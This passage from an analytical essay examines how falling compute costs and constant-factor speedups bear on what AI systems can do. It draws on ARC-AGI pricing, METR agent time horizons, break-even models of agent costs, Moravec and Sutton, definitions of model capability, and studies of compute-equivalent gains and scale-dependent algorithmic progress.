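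Someone who needed 75% accuracy from an off-the-shelf model probably couldn't buy it for most of 2025, and then could for a tenth of the human price of $5. If the price had fallen steadily from $26 to 49 cents, it would have reached $5 in about May. But in late April the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested scored 53%, and GPT-5 scored only 65.7% that summer.

The dates also depend on the cost of human labor. If a worker earns $15 an hour and needs five minutes per puzzle, each puzzle costs $1.25, and the crossing for scores above 90% still falls in early 2026. Vahdati and colleagues say that even the most efficient frontier models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human cognitive effort, so by their measure no crossing had happened. If the model were Opus 4.6, that ratio would put human effort at less than ten cents a puzzle, far below what ARC Prize paid.

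By November 2026 the puzzles no longer separated the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries since June that scored exactly 98.5%. It also lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 87.5%, which o3-preview needed 1,024 runs per puzzle to reach. If "27B" means 27 billion parameters, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and would fit on a gaming GPU.

### Fewer runs by a better model

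Most of the 390-fold saving came from using fewer tokens rather than from cheaper computation. ARC Prize prices o3-preview's tokens at $80 per million, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro's output tokens cost $168 per million. Since the price per token roughly doubled, the number of tokens must have fallen about 800-fold.

o3-preview wrote about 56,000 tokens per run in both of its settings. The expensive setting only added more runs, and many of them ran in parallel, since the time per puzzle rose only from 1.3 minutes to 14. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64 per puzzle, so it can have written at most about 69,000 billed tokens, little more than o3-preview wrote in one run. Vahdati and colleagues also attribute most of the saving to less parallel work.

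The ENIAC forecast was the same calculation whether it took a day or five minutes, whereas here a better-trained model found the answer in roughly one run where an older one needed a thousand. A buyer who only wants solved puzzles doesn't care how the improvement was made, but because the calculation itself changed, this case is evidence more about prices and budgets than about constant-factor speedups.

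The size of the saving is uncertain too. OpenAI had not set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated one from other models' prices. It has revised the estimate at least twice, switching to the price of o1-pro in March 2025 and to that of the cheaper o3-pro in December. The forum comment from November 2025 still gives about $200 a puzzle for the 75.7% result. At that price, the 100 puzzles would have cost $20,000, twice the leaderboard's limit, and GPT-5.2 Pro's saving would have been nearly 3,000-fold.

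A list price also includes the seller's profit, and sellers can charge more for a model that has no rival, so prices can fall without any change in the computation. Later models may also have learned more about such puzzles. The training puzzles have been public since 2019, and Chollet and colleagues warn that testing commercial models on unpublished puzzles exposes those puzzles to the companies that run the models.

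At $26, o3-preview wasn't the cheapest way to solve the puzzles in 2024 either. ARC Prize noted at the time that a large combination of low-compute programs from its competition could score 81% on a private set. But people had built those programs for this one test, whereas o3-preview was a general-purpose model.

### Work that takes people hours

Puzzles are small and easy to mark, but few people would pay for a solution outside a test. Software engineering is closer to work that people buy. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the jobs that the model completes half the time.

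Ord asks what those jobs cost in his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*. He divides the cost of running the model on a job at its time horizon by the hours a person would need. A model that uses $26 of compute on a job that would take a person two hours therefore costs $13 an hour, however long the model runs. He could not use METR's total spending because METR keeps running a model until its results stop improving, and sometimes far longer.

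Ord instead used a chart from METR that shows how each model's time horizon grows as more money is spent running it. A human engineer costs $120 an hour on both short and long jobs. For the models, extra spending eventually stops increasing the time horizon. At their most economical, the models cost between 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and $40 an hour, for o3. Near their limits, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350.

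GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute jobs, or about $10 per job, while the engineer charged $90. On two-hour jobs it cost $120 an hour, or $240 per job, the same as the engineer. A job 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much with GPT-5.

Equal prices don't make the agent a good deal, because it fails half the time. Suppose a buyer tries the agent first, has someone check the result and pays an engineer only if the agent failed. If an attempt costs a, a check costs v, the agent succeeds with probability q and the engineer charges h, the expected cost is a + v + (1 − q)h. This is less than h only if

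a + v < q × h.

For the 45-minute job, q × h is $45 and the attempt costs $10, so using the agent saves money if an engineer can check the result in less than about 17 minutes. For the two-hour job, q × h is $120 and the attempt costs $240, so using the agent loses money even before the engineer checks the result.

These figures are rough. METR appears to have estimated its prices for the OpenAI models based on an earlier model, and Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. At a quarter of the cost, the two-hour job would also be worth more than it cost, provided that checking took less than half an hour. Ord compares only a handful of models, none newer than GPT-5, and prices have fallen since. He says he has moderate evidence that hourly costs rise as models take on longer jobs, and he expects practical use to lag further behind METR's trend.

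### How much a cheaper agent helps

Long jobs cost so much partly because the agent has more chances to fail. *Agent economics*, a forum post, describes a simple model of these costs in which the agent's chance of success halves with every extra half-life of job length. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour jobs, 25% of two-hour jobs and about 6% of four-hour jobs.

Suppose such an agent costs c for each hour a person would need, and the person charges w an hour. A job of L hours takes 2^(L/H) attempts on average, where H is the half-life, so a success costs cL × 2^(L/H) and the person charges wL. The two are equal when

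L = H × log₂(w/c).

Suppose a person costs $120 an hour (w), an agent costs $12 an hour (c), and the agent's chance of success halves with each additional hour of task length. The agent then breaks even with the person on tasks of 3.3 hours. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises the break-even length to 6.6 hours, but at that length it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, and someone has to check the attempts to find the success. If each check costs $20, a hundred checks cost $2,000 for a job that a person would do for $800.

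| Agent | Break-even length, free checking | Break-even length, $20 per check |
|---|---|---|
| $12 an hour, half-life of one hour | 3.3 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Ten times cheaper | 6.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Original price, half-life of two hours | 6.6 hours | 5.9 hours |

When checking is free, a tenfold speedup is worth as much as doubling the half-life in this example. When checking costs money, the more reliable agent does better because it needs fewer checks as well as fewer attempts. Amdahl's law applies again, with checking as the part that doesn't speed up. *On economics of A S I agents*, a follow-up post, concludes that human checking is the main cost of complex tasks. Even with a gentler curve for the agent's failures, it finds that the agent's costs still grow faster than a person's.

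Neither post measures real jobs. The assumption that each attempt starts from scratch is also pessimistic, because an agent that saves its work can retry only the failed step. When a program can check the work, as with software that has good automatic tests, the first column of the table is more relevant.

A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* questions the assumption that a job twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If longer jobs are worth disproportionately more, rising costs matter less. This seems plausible when nobody suitable is free to do the work, since a project that needs one person for a month may be impossible to split among thirty people for a day each. But if a buyer can hire an engineer at $120 an hour, she should still pay no more for the AI than the engineer would charge, however valuable the result.

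Newer price data show how much buyers can save by choosing a different model. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs models through a standard set of tests, found in July that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 per task, about a third as much as Claude Fable 5, which had a similar score. Two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 cost 55 and 21 cents and scored lower. These are costs per task attempted, and there is no figure for what a person would charge for the same tasks, so we can't use them to tell when an answer began to cost less than it is worth.

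### New tests, higher bills

While the old puzzles became cheap to solve, ARC Prize made harder ones. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. Late that year Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% for 81 cents a puzzle. With software from the company Poetiq that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers, it solved 54% for $31 a puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues. The cost per solved puzzle rose from $2.60 to $57. Early in 2026 Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 84.6% for $13.62 a puzzle, or about $16 per solved puzzle.

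ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, consists of small games in which players must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that running Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 of them cost more than $10,000 and set a record score of 1.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and almost 100% with software that preserved its reasoning and condensed long histories. R&D World gives the costs as $26,098 and $18,817, which makes the second set-up 28% cheaper. Both set-ups cost more than the $10,000 limit stated in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

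This fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the cost of running the record-holding model keeps rising. It also happens partly because ARC Prize designs each version to defeat the systems available at the time. A random sample of jobs that people want done would probably include many that today's models already do cheaply. Chollet and colleagues nevertheless think that many problems AI could solve are still too expensive for society, and that falling costs will make more of them affordable.

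If Astra played the same 55 games, the cheaper run cost about $340 a game, enough to pay an engineer for nearly three hours at $120 an hour. Vahdati and colleagues report that more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games in a preview of ARC-AGI-3, so a game probably takes an ordinary player much less time than that, and people are probably still cheaper.

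## Does a system have an ability that nobody can afford to use?

Few people would pay about $340 to have GPT-6 Astra play one of the small ARC-AGI-3 games, but it would be odd to say that Astra can't play them, since it would be no better at them if the price fell to a cent.

This intuition supports a more basic reply to the argument about constant-factor speedups than the one about waiting for cheaper hardware. The reply would hold even if computing never got cheaper. According to Premise 4, a speedup doesn't change the result of the computation, so the fast and slow methods give the same output for every input, and it is hard to see how one could have an ability that the other lacks. On this view, anyone who wants to know what AI can do should ask which methods exist and what they would produce with enough compute, since prices only determine who uses the methods and when.

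### Brute force and the bitter lesson

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the computer scientist Hans Moravec (1976) wrote that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and that these were impractical only because computers were too weak. He compared looking for more efficient methods first to designing the perfect aeroplane before anyone had flown. With enough power, he argued, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can improve the wings later.

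Moravec also estimated how much computing power was missing. He reckoned that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, each on a whole image of a million points. A PDP-10, the kind of computer he used, took 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He lowered this factor to about 100,000 because a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of an image. A separate estimate, based on the number of neurons in the brain and how often each can change state, gave a factor of about a million. He expected a million dollars to buy that much power within ten years.

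Human-level machine vision did not arrive by 1986, possibly because computing power was not the only thing missing. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) raised this possibility within weeks of Moravec's essay. The commenter was probably John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, since the file carries his initials. He called the essay's claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times more power.

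The commenter also proposed a way to check whether machine vision lacked only speed. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one picture fully, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed were the only obstacle, he should have been able to demonstrate machine vision slowly.

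The same check works for other abilities. ENIAC's 24-hour forecast passed it, and so did the version of GameNGen that drew *Doom* at 1.5 frames a second. The slow method already produced the result in both cases, so it makes sense to say that the ability existed but took too long to use. Vision in 1976 failed the check because faster machines would only have produced the same inadequate results sooner. Faster machines might still have helped researchers find a better method. Moravec argued that they would let researchers compare impractical schemes by experiment, and the commenter agreed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

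Parts of Moravec's essay support the other side. He complained that the shortage of computing power made some problems "impossibly difficult", which is a strange way to describe problems that people already know how to solve, unless being able to solve a problem includes being able to pay for the solution. He also noted that the cost of electronics usually fell tenfold every five years but could fall a hundredfold in that time once it was low enough to open a mass market, as had happened with transistor radios and was happening with pocket calculators. A speedup that brings a product within ordinary budgets can therefore lead to further price cuts.

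Supporters of the reply can also cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods exploiting more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject, by a large margin. In chess, researchers had tried to encode what human players understand, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Something similar happened in Go 20 years later. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. He argues that most researchers work as if their compute were fixed, although much more becomes available in slightly longer than a typical project takes.

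Sutton's claim is about which methods researchers should pursue, and he doesn't discuss whether an ability exists before anyone can pay for it. His chess example counts against the reply. A program that searched every line of play to the end would play perfectly, and writing one takes no new idea. Yet we say computers became able to beat the world champion when a program could search deeply enough in the time allowed, not when someone first knew how to write the exhaustive one. Sutton gives part of the credit for that to special hardware and software. Faster code, like a cheaper chip, lets general methods do more computation for the same money, so it isn't the kind of shortcut he warns against.

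### What "can" requires

Whether an expensive ability counts as an ability depends on how we define the term. Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* because they found that people who test AI models constantly talk about capabilities without saying what they are. The definition starts from the old idea that a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried.

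On this account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task. Background conditions are the circumstances of the test. For a person judging whether vases are forgeries, they include the lighting and the time allowed per vase. For a language model, they include the prompt's wording and the procedure for choosing each word. Counting only attempts rules out lucky answers. If a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question is, and the question is 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. A tester can expose this by changing 23 to 24 and seeing whether the answer changes.

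Under this definition, suitable conditions only have to be possible, so a model that could solve a puzzle with $4,560 of computing has the ability even if nobody ever spends the money. Harding and Sharadin also identify a model by its parameters and architecture, and so by the function it computes, whatever hardware or software runs it. FlashAttention computes the same function as standard attention with less memory and time, so by this definition it can't give an existing model a new capability, however large the speedup.

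This clearly supports the reply, but that support depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin consider that largely a matter of convention, and they allow that someone could ascribe capabilities to a model running on particular hardware. They chose not to because people rarely talk about what GPT-4 can do on a specific set of chips. But people do talk that way when speed is part of the task. For example, the notable claim about GameNGen was that it ran *Doom* at 20 frames a second on one chip.

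Harding and Sharadin also define a narrower kind of ability, which a model has in the setting where people use it. To test for it, testers hold fixed whatever the user can't change. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer that a model writes, the model keeps its general ability to write such answers but lacks that ability as deployed. Philosophers say that the filter masks the ability, much as thick bubble wrap masks your ability to break the vase inside. Harding and Sharadin don't apply this idea to price, but it fits. If a company limits the compute that each answer may use, the limit masks any ability that needs more, and a fast enough method removes the mask.

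A budget can also affect whether a model is reliable. The agent with a half-life of one hour completes about 6% of four-hour jobs. But if a program can check each result and the attempts are independent, five attempts give a 28% chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts give 96%. With a tenfold speedup, a budget that paid for five attempts can pay for 50. Harding and Sharadin would presumably count the retries as a background condition or, if the surrounding software were complex enough, as part of a new model, but the user gets a dependable tool either way.

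With unlimited retries, however, almost anything would count as capable. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. They conclude that very few claims about its abilities are true, even though it could produce any text by luck. Suppose UNIFORM were paired with a program that recognises correct answers and could retry until it found one. For a 20-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,000, this would take about 10⁹⁴ attempts on average. The combined system would eventually answer every such question correctly, and it would pass the test of changing the numbers in the question. Hardly anyone would say that it can do mathematics, so even defenders of the reply have to put some limit on resources.

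### Do only enormous gaps count?

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a machine and tries to tell which it is. If no conversation exceeds 10²⁰ bits, a very generous limit, a finite table could list every possible conversation with a suitable human reply to each. A computer that looked up its replies in this table would pass the test, but the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe.

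It is therefore trivial that a computer with unlimited resources could pass the test. Aaronson thinks the interesting question is whether the resources must grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as they do for the table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) adds that the answers must also come fast enough to satisfy the person asking the questions.

Aaronson gives another example in which having a method isn't enough. In 2011 the largest known prime number was 2^43,112,609 − 1. A simple program is guaranteed to find the next prime after it, yet nobody calls that next prime known. He attributes this to our having an efficient method for writing out the digits of the first number but no method that is provably as efficient for finding the second. If he is right, we already consider how much computation a method takes when we decide what we know, and it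 would be strange to ignore that when we decide what a machine can do.

But Aaronson doesn't think that small differences in running time matter in this way. He writes that whether a computation takes 10 seconds or 20 is a question for engineers. Complexity theorists are interested in gaps so vast that one has to treat them as differences in kind, and he places the boundary between polynomial and exponential growth. He rejects smaller gaps, such as the one between n steps and 2n, because they are too sensitive to technology and to details of how one models the computer. By this standard, a tenfold speedup never creates a difference in kind.

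Aaronson's standard is a poor fit for the cases here, though, because a growth rate describes how running time rises with the size of a problem, and a task of one fixed size has only a running time. The 1950 weather forecast had the same growth rate when it took 24 hours as when it took five minutes. Aaronson acknowledges a similar difficulty with the Turing test, where he finds it unclear whether conversations of unlimited length even make sense. His reason for rejecting small gaps also doesn't apply when the question is what someone can do with today's machines, because the answer to that question should depend on technology.

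### One more step

If growth rates can't mark the boundary between feasible and infeasible computations, something else must, but according to an old argument, nothing can. A computation of one step is feasible. If a computation of some length is feasible, so is one that is a single step longer, since the extra step takes perhaps a billionth of a second. Repeating this reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that a computation of 10¹⁰⁰ steps is feasible. The philosopher Michael Dummett discussed an argument of this form under the name Wang's paradox. It resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

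In 1971 the logician Rohit Parikh considered a theory of arithmetic in which adding one to a feasible number always gives another feasible number, but some enormous number isn't feasible. The theory contains a contradiction, but he showed that if the enormous number is large enough, any proof of the contradiction is too long for anyone to write out. This helps explain how people can reason sensibly with a vague idea of feasibility, but it doesn't show where the threshold is.

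Like "affordable", "feasible" has no boundary until we say whose budget it is and what it is for, and then it often has a precise one. A forecast that must be ready for the six o'clock news is late at one second past six. A system that costs $10,001 to test doesn't qualify for a leaderboard with a limit of $10,000. In these cases some single extra step does make the difference, so the premise that one more step never matters is false.

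Some budgets are inexact even then. The shop owner wouldn't cancel over a price a thousandth of a cent above her one-cent limit. Suppose the limit lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1.25 cents, and she couldn't say exactly where. A tenfold speedup still brings the price clearly below that range, but a threefold speedup brings it to 1.07 cents, and then there may be no fact about whether she can afford it. So the argument works only if the speedup is large compared with the range of possible limits, as a factor of ten usually is.

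### Access and performance

The same speedup can help people in different ways, depending on their budgets. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. For example, training a program to classify ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each developer can train a better model for the same money.

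Suppose three developers can spend $1 million, $10 million and $100 million on a training run. One ability requires a $5 million run, and another requires a $500 million run. A method that is ten times more efficient cuts these costs to $500,000 and $50 million. The smallest developer gains the cheaper ability, which the other two already had. The largest gains the more expensive one, which nobody had. The middle developer gains neither, because it already had the cheaper ability and still can't afford the other.

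The smallest developer's gain fits the reply well, since the ability already existed and the new method only spread it. The same is mostly true of the results that Coates and colleagues got from three machines after Le and colleagues had used a thousand. The largest developer's gain fits less well. To get it without the new method, someone would have had to spend $500 million, five times the largest budget available, and even that would have worked only if extra compute could fully substitute for the method.

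Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread. In their basic model, everyone gets the better method. If the largest developer kept it secret, the smallest would gain nothing. They also note that some tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, have a ceiling on performance, so for those tasks a more efficient method mainly widens access.

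Whether a speedup adds an ability therefore depends on which of the following claims is at stake.

| What "AI can do this" means | Does a constant-factor speedup make it true? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An existing model would do it with enough time, money and memory | No, it was already true | Astra playing a game for $340 |
| A particular machine does it by a deadline that is part of the task | Yes, if the old method was too slow | Forecasting tomorrow's weather today |
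| A particular buyer can get it done within her budget | Yes, if the price falls below her limit | Sorting the shop's email |
| Somebody has a system that does it | Only if the old cost was above everyone's budget | The $500 million training run |

Even the meaning in the top row, which favours the reply, applies only to models that exist. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so if nobody has paid for the training run, there are no parameters yet and therefore no model that could have the ability. Defenders of the reply have to say instead that the old method would produce such a model if someone paid for the run.

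That is a prediction, and the commenter's check from 1976 can't confirm it, because nobody will pay for the slow demonstration it requires. According to Pilz and colleagues, a model's performance on direct measures such as predicting the next word improves continuously, but abilities such as solving coding problems may appear abruptly and are harder to predict. More compute can also give disappointing results, as Coates and colleagues found with their largest network.

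## How far can extra compute stand in for a faster method?

Researchers can partly test whether an old method would match a new one with enough compute. They can measure how the old method improves as it gets more compute, then use the trend to estimate how much more it would need to catch up.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measure how far extra compute can stand in for a faster method. They call this measure the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps.

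1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C and the old method.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same training compute that also uses the new method.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ with which the old method alone would reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model with a calculator does as well on a test as a plain model trained with five times the compute, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5.

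Davidson and colleagues had no budget to train models for the comparison, so they used published results, and many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests is more than 20. On question answering, it beat a model with about seven times its training compute, so the lower bound there is 7.

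The gain therefore depends on the test, because a calculator doesn't help a model write essays, while 20 times more training compute improves almost everything it does.

Measuring compute in FLOP also misses some speedups. FlashAttention runs much faster than the standard attention implementation but does slightly more arithmetic, so its compute-equivalent gain is a little below 1.

### Training more or searching longer

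A developer can use extra compute for training or for inference. Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how much one can substitute for the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. AlphaZero programs also search ahead before each move, and Jones varied that search from 1 to 512 positions. He rated the programs by having them play each other, 1,024 games per pair, and by testing the best against a program that plays perfectly at these board sizes.

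On the 9 × 9 board, a program with ten times more training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position. Jones was surprised that search could replace so much training, since search seemed to take far less compute. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training must prepare the network for all of them.

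In the same experiment, the compute needed to learn perfect play in Hex rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. A tenfold speedup therefore extends perfect play by only slightly more than one board size.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far several techniques can trade one for the other. The table converts their estimates from powers of ten into multiples.

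| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Pruning, which removes the least important parameters | about 10 times more | about 10 times less |
| Searching ahead in Hex | 40 times, either way | 40 times, either way |
| Sampling many answers that are costly to check | 10 times less | 28 times more |
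| Sampling many answers that are cheap to check | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

Villalobos and Atkinson found the millionfold exchange only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs, where a program can check whether an answer is right, for example by running automatic tests on code. For most language tasks, they expect that a developer could train with a tenth of the compute and make up for it with 10 to 100 times more inference. They also expect that combining techniques would save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

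Figures from after reasoning models appeared are similar. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares how many tokens models need to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond. The larger models needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. But smaller models use less compute per token. According to Villalobos and Atkinson, the compute for one inference is roughly the square root of the training compute. By that rule, the smaller models used only about 4.6 times as much inference compute as the larger ones.

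The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute is different for reinforcement learning. Based on the slopes Ord read from OpenAI's o1 chart, using ten times more compute for inference improves performance about as much as using a hundred times more for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since then.

In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, a developer that has spent 10²⁶ FLOP on training and 10²⁶ FLOP on inference can double its output by doubling either amount. In practice, according to the article, this exchange works only within a limited range, often a few powers of ten. Outside that range, extra compute of one kind replaces less and less of the other.

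### Steps that must run in order

Running 10,000 copies of a language model can produce 10,000 answers at once, but it doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner, because the model chooses each token in light of the ones before it. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and needs 100,000 tokens to reason through a problem, which takes about 17 minutes. A method that needs a tenth as many tokens, or writes each one ten times as fast, cuts the wait to under two minutes, while running ten copies of the model leaves it unchanged. Splitting the model across more chips speeds up each token, but only until the chips spend most of their time exchanging data.

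Cutting the number of denoising steps made GameNGen playable. Buying 13 chips would not have made the 64-step version playable, because the steps have to run in order.

Exchange rates measured in FLOP don't account for how long the extra compute takes to run. Repeated sampling adds the least delay, because the attempts are independent and can run in parallel. A tree search like AlphaZero's runs in parallel less efficiently, because it uses earlier results to decide which position to examine next. Examining many positions at once therefore wastes some effort on lines of play that the search would otherwise have dropped.

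### More attempts, smaller gains

Extra attempts keep helping for longer when the answers can be checked. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If a program can recognise the right answer, ten attempts give a 97% chance of finding it. If nothing can check the answers, the usual approach is to take the most common one. This is sometimes right with a handful of samples, but almost always wrong with a thousand. This helps explain why Villalobos and Atkinson found that sampling could make good use of a million times more inference compute when answers were easy to check, but only 28 times more when they were hard to check.

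Searching ahead in Hex also has diminishing returns. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's experiment and found that the rate at which training and search can replace each other depends on how well the program already plays. Weak programs needed 40 times more search to make up for ten times less training. Close to perfect play, 40 times more training replaced only about 13 times as much search. For perfect play, a single combination of training and search used the least compute, and neither could replace the other.

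Programs that relied on larger networks stopped improving at a strength where a perfect player would beat them in about 95% of games, and only more search improved them beyond that. At that level, more training could no longer substitute for more search, so the price of training wasn't the obstacle.

### More compute than anyone has

Matching a better method with extra compute sometimes takes more compute than anyone can buy. The largest gain that Davidson and colleagues report is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 models on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences between answers. The fine-tuning added about 0.3% to the training compute. They report that getting the same improvement at following instructions from more training compute alone would have taken over 3,900 times as much.

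Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. If the same multiple of at least 3,900 held at that scale, getting the improvement through extra training alone would cost at least $195 billion. This is an extreme case, since the InstructGPT method gave no gain on many other language tests.

Sometimes no finite amount of extra compute can stand in for a better method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that if the old method's performance levels off below the target, the compute it would need is in effect infinite. In that case, only the new method can provide the capability, even in principle.

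### Methods that gain more at larger scale

A constant-factor speedup has the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this is also true of the gains from improvements in language models. They mainly compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that many language models used before the transformer appeared in 2017. They trained small versions of both on web text and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token.

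A transformer needed about 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and an LSTM needed 6.28 times as much. The LSTM needed 26 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lower loss of 4.4.

The reason is that the two kinds of network improve at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues fitted each with a curve of the form

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is the training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs an amount proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The multiple it needs grows as C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger.

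The next table applies the fitted curves to larger models. The last column shows how long a developer would have to wait for the extra compute if its training budget grew fivefold a year.

| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of that compute an LSTM would need | Years of fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁰ | about 540 | 3.9 |
| 2 × 10²³ | about 10,000 | 5.7 |
| 10²⁶ | about 120,000 | 7.2 |

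Only the first row falls within the range of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues take the third as the 2025 frontier. The last is roughly the size of today's largest training runs, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Taken literally, the last row means an LSTM would need about 10³¹ FLOP to match a model that developers can train now.

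The transformer isn't a constant-factor speedup over the LSTM, so the "years gained" formula gives no single answer for it. A team with a tiny budget that kept using LSTMs would fall about a year behind. A leading developer would fall more than seven years behind, and the gap would widen as its competitors trained larger transformers.

These multiples measure FLOP, not running time. An LSTM must process a passage one token at a time, while a transformer can process all the tokens at once during training. With many chips, the difference in training time is therefore probably larger than the difference in compute.

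A second scale-dependent improvement was a better division of compute between model size and data. A rule published in 2020 put most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022 researchers showed that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting the rule is worth nearly a factor of ten at the 2025 frontier. Forethought notes that the two rules give about the same result at 10²⁰ FLOP, so an experiment that small would have shown no difference.

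Most other improvements behaved like small constant-factor speedups. Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, including a new way of encoding word order. Multiplying the gains measured for each change separately predicted a 3.43-fold gain, but the four changes together gave only 1.33-fold. Estimating total progress by multiplying separately measured speedups will therefore probably give too high a figure.

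Gundlach and colleagues attribute a combined 21,400-fold gain over LSTMs by 2025 to the improvements they studied. Forethought reports that the gain is only 155-fold if training compute stays fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the measured progress therefore came from using the same few methods at larger scale.

The measured gain also depends on the baseline. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large modern transformers with LSTMs, the gain grew by about 63% a year, but the same models showed a constant twofold gain over plain transformers.

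### How far to trust the extrapolation

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds these results persuasive but warns against relying on one study. The LSTM experiments all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the conclusions extend to about 10²³. If the gap between two curves depends on scale, that relationship could change somewhere in that range.

When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents a quarter larger or smaller, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The size of the gap at the frontier is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 70. The evidence that the gap widens over the range they measured is much stronger, because the fitted curves follow the data closely.

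LSTMs may also have been trained with worse settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. As a precedent, Gundlach and colleagues cite stochastic gradient descent, an older training procedure that long seemed much worse for transformers than the now-standard one, until researchers found settings that made it nearly as good.

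Better training data is a rival explanation for much of the recent progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes an experiment that combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data gave the same improvement as 12 times more compute, while better models gave the same improvement as only 3.7 times more. The oldest design tested, GPT-2, is a transformer, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

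The article also argues that compute-equivalent gain undervalues research on models, because that research mattered mainly for making large training runs possible by keeping the calculations stable and within memory and bandwidth limits. If that is right, some methods that look worthless in a small test are indispensable in a large one.

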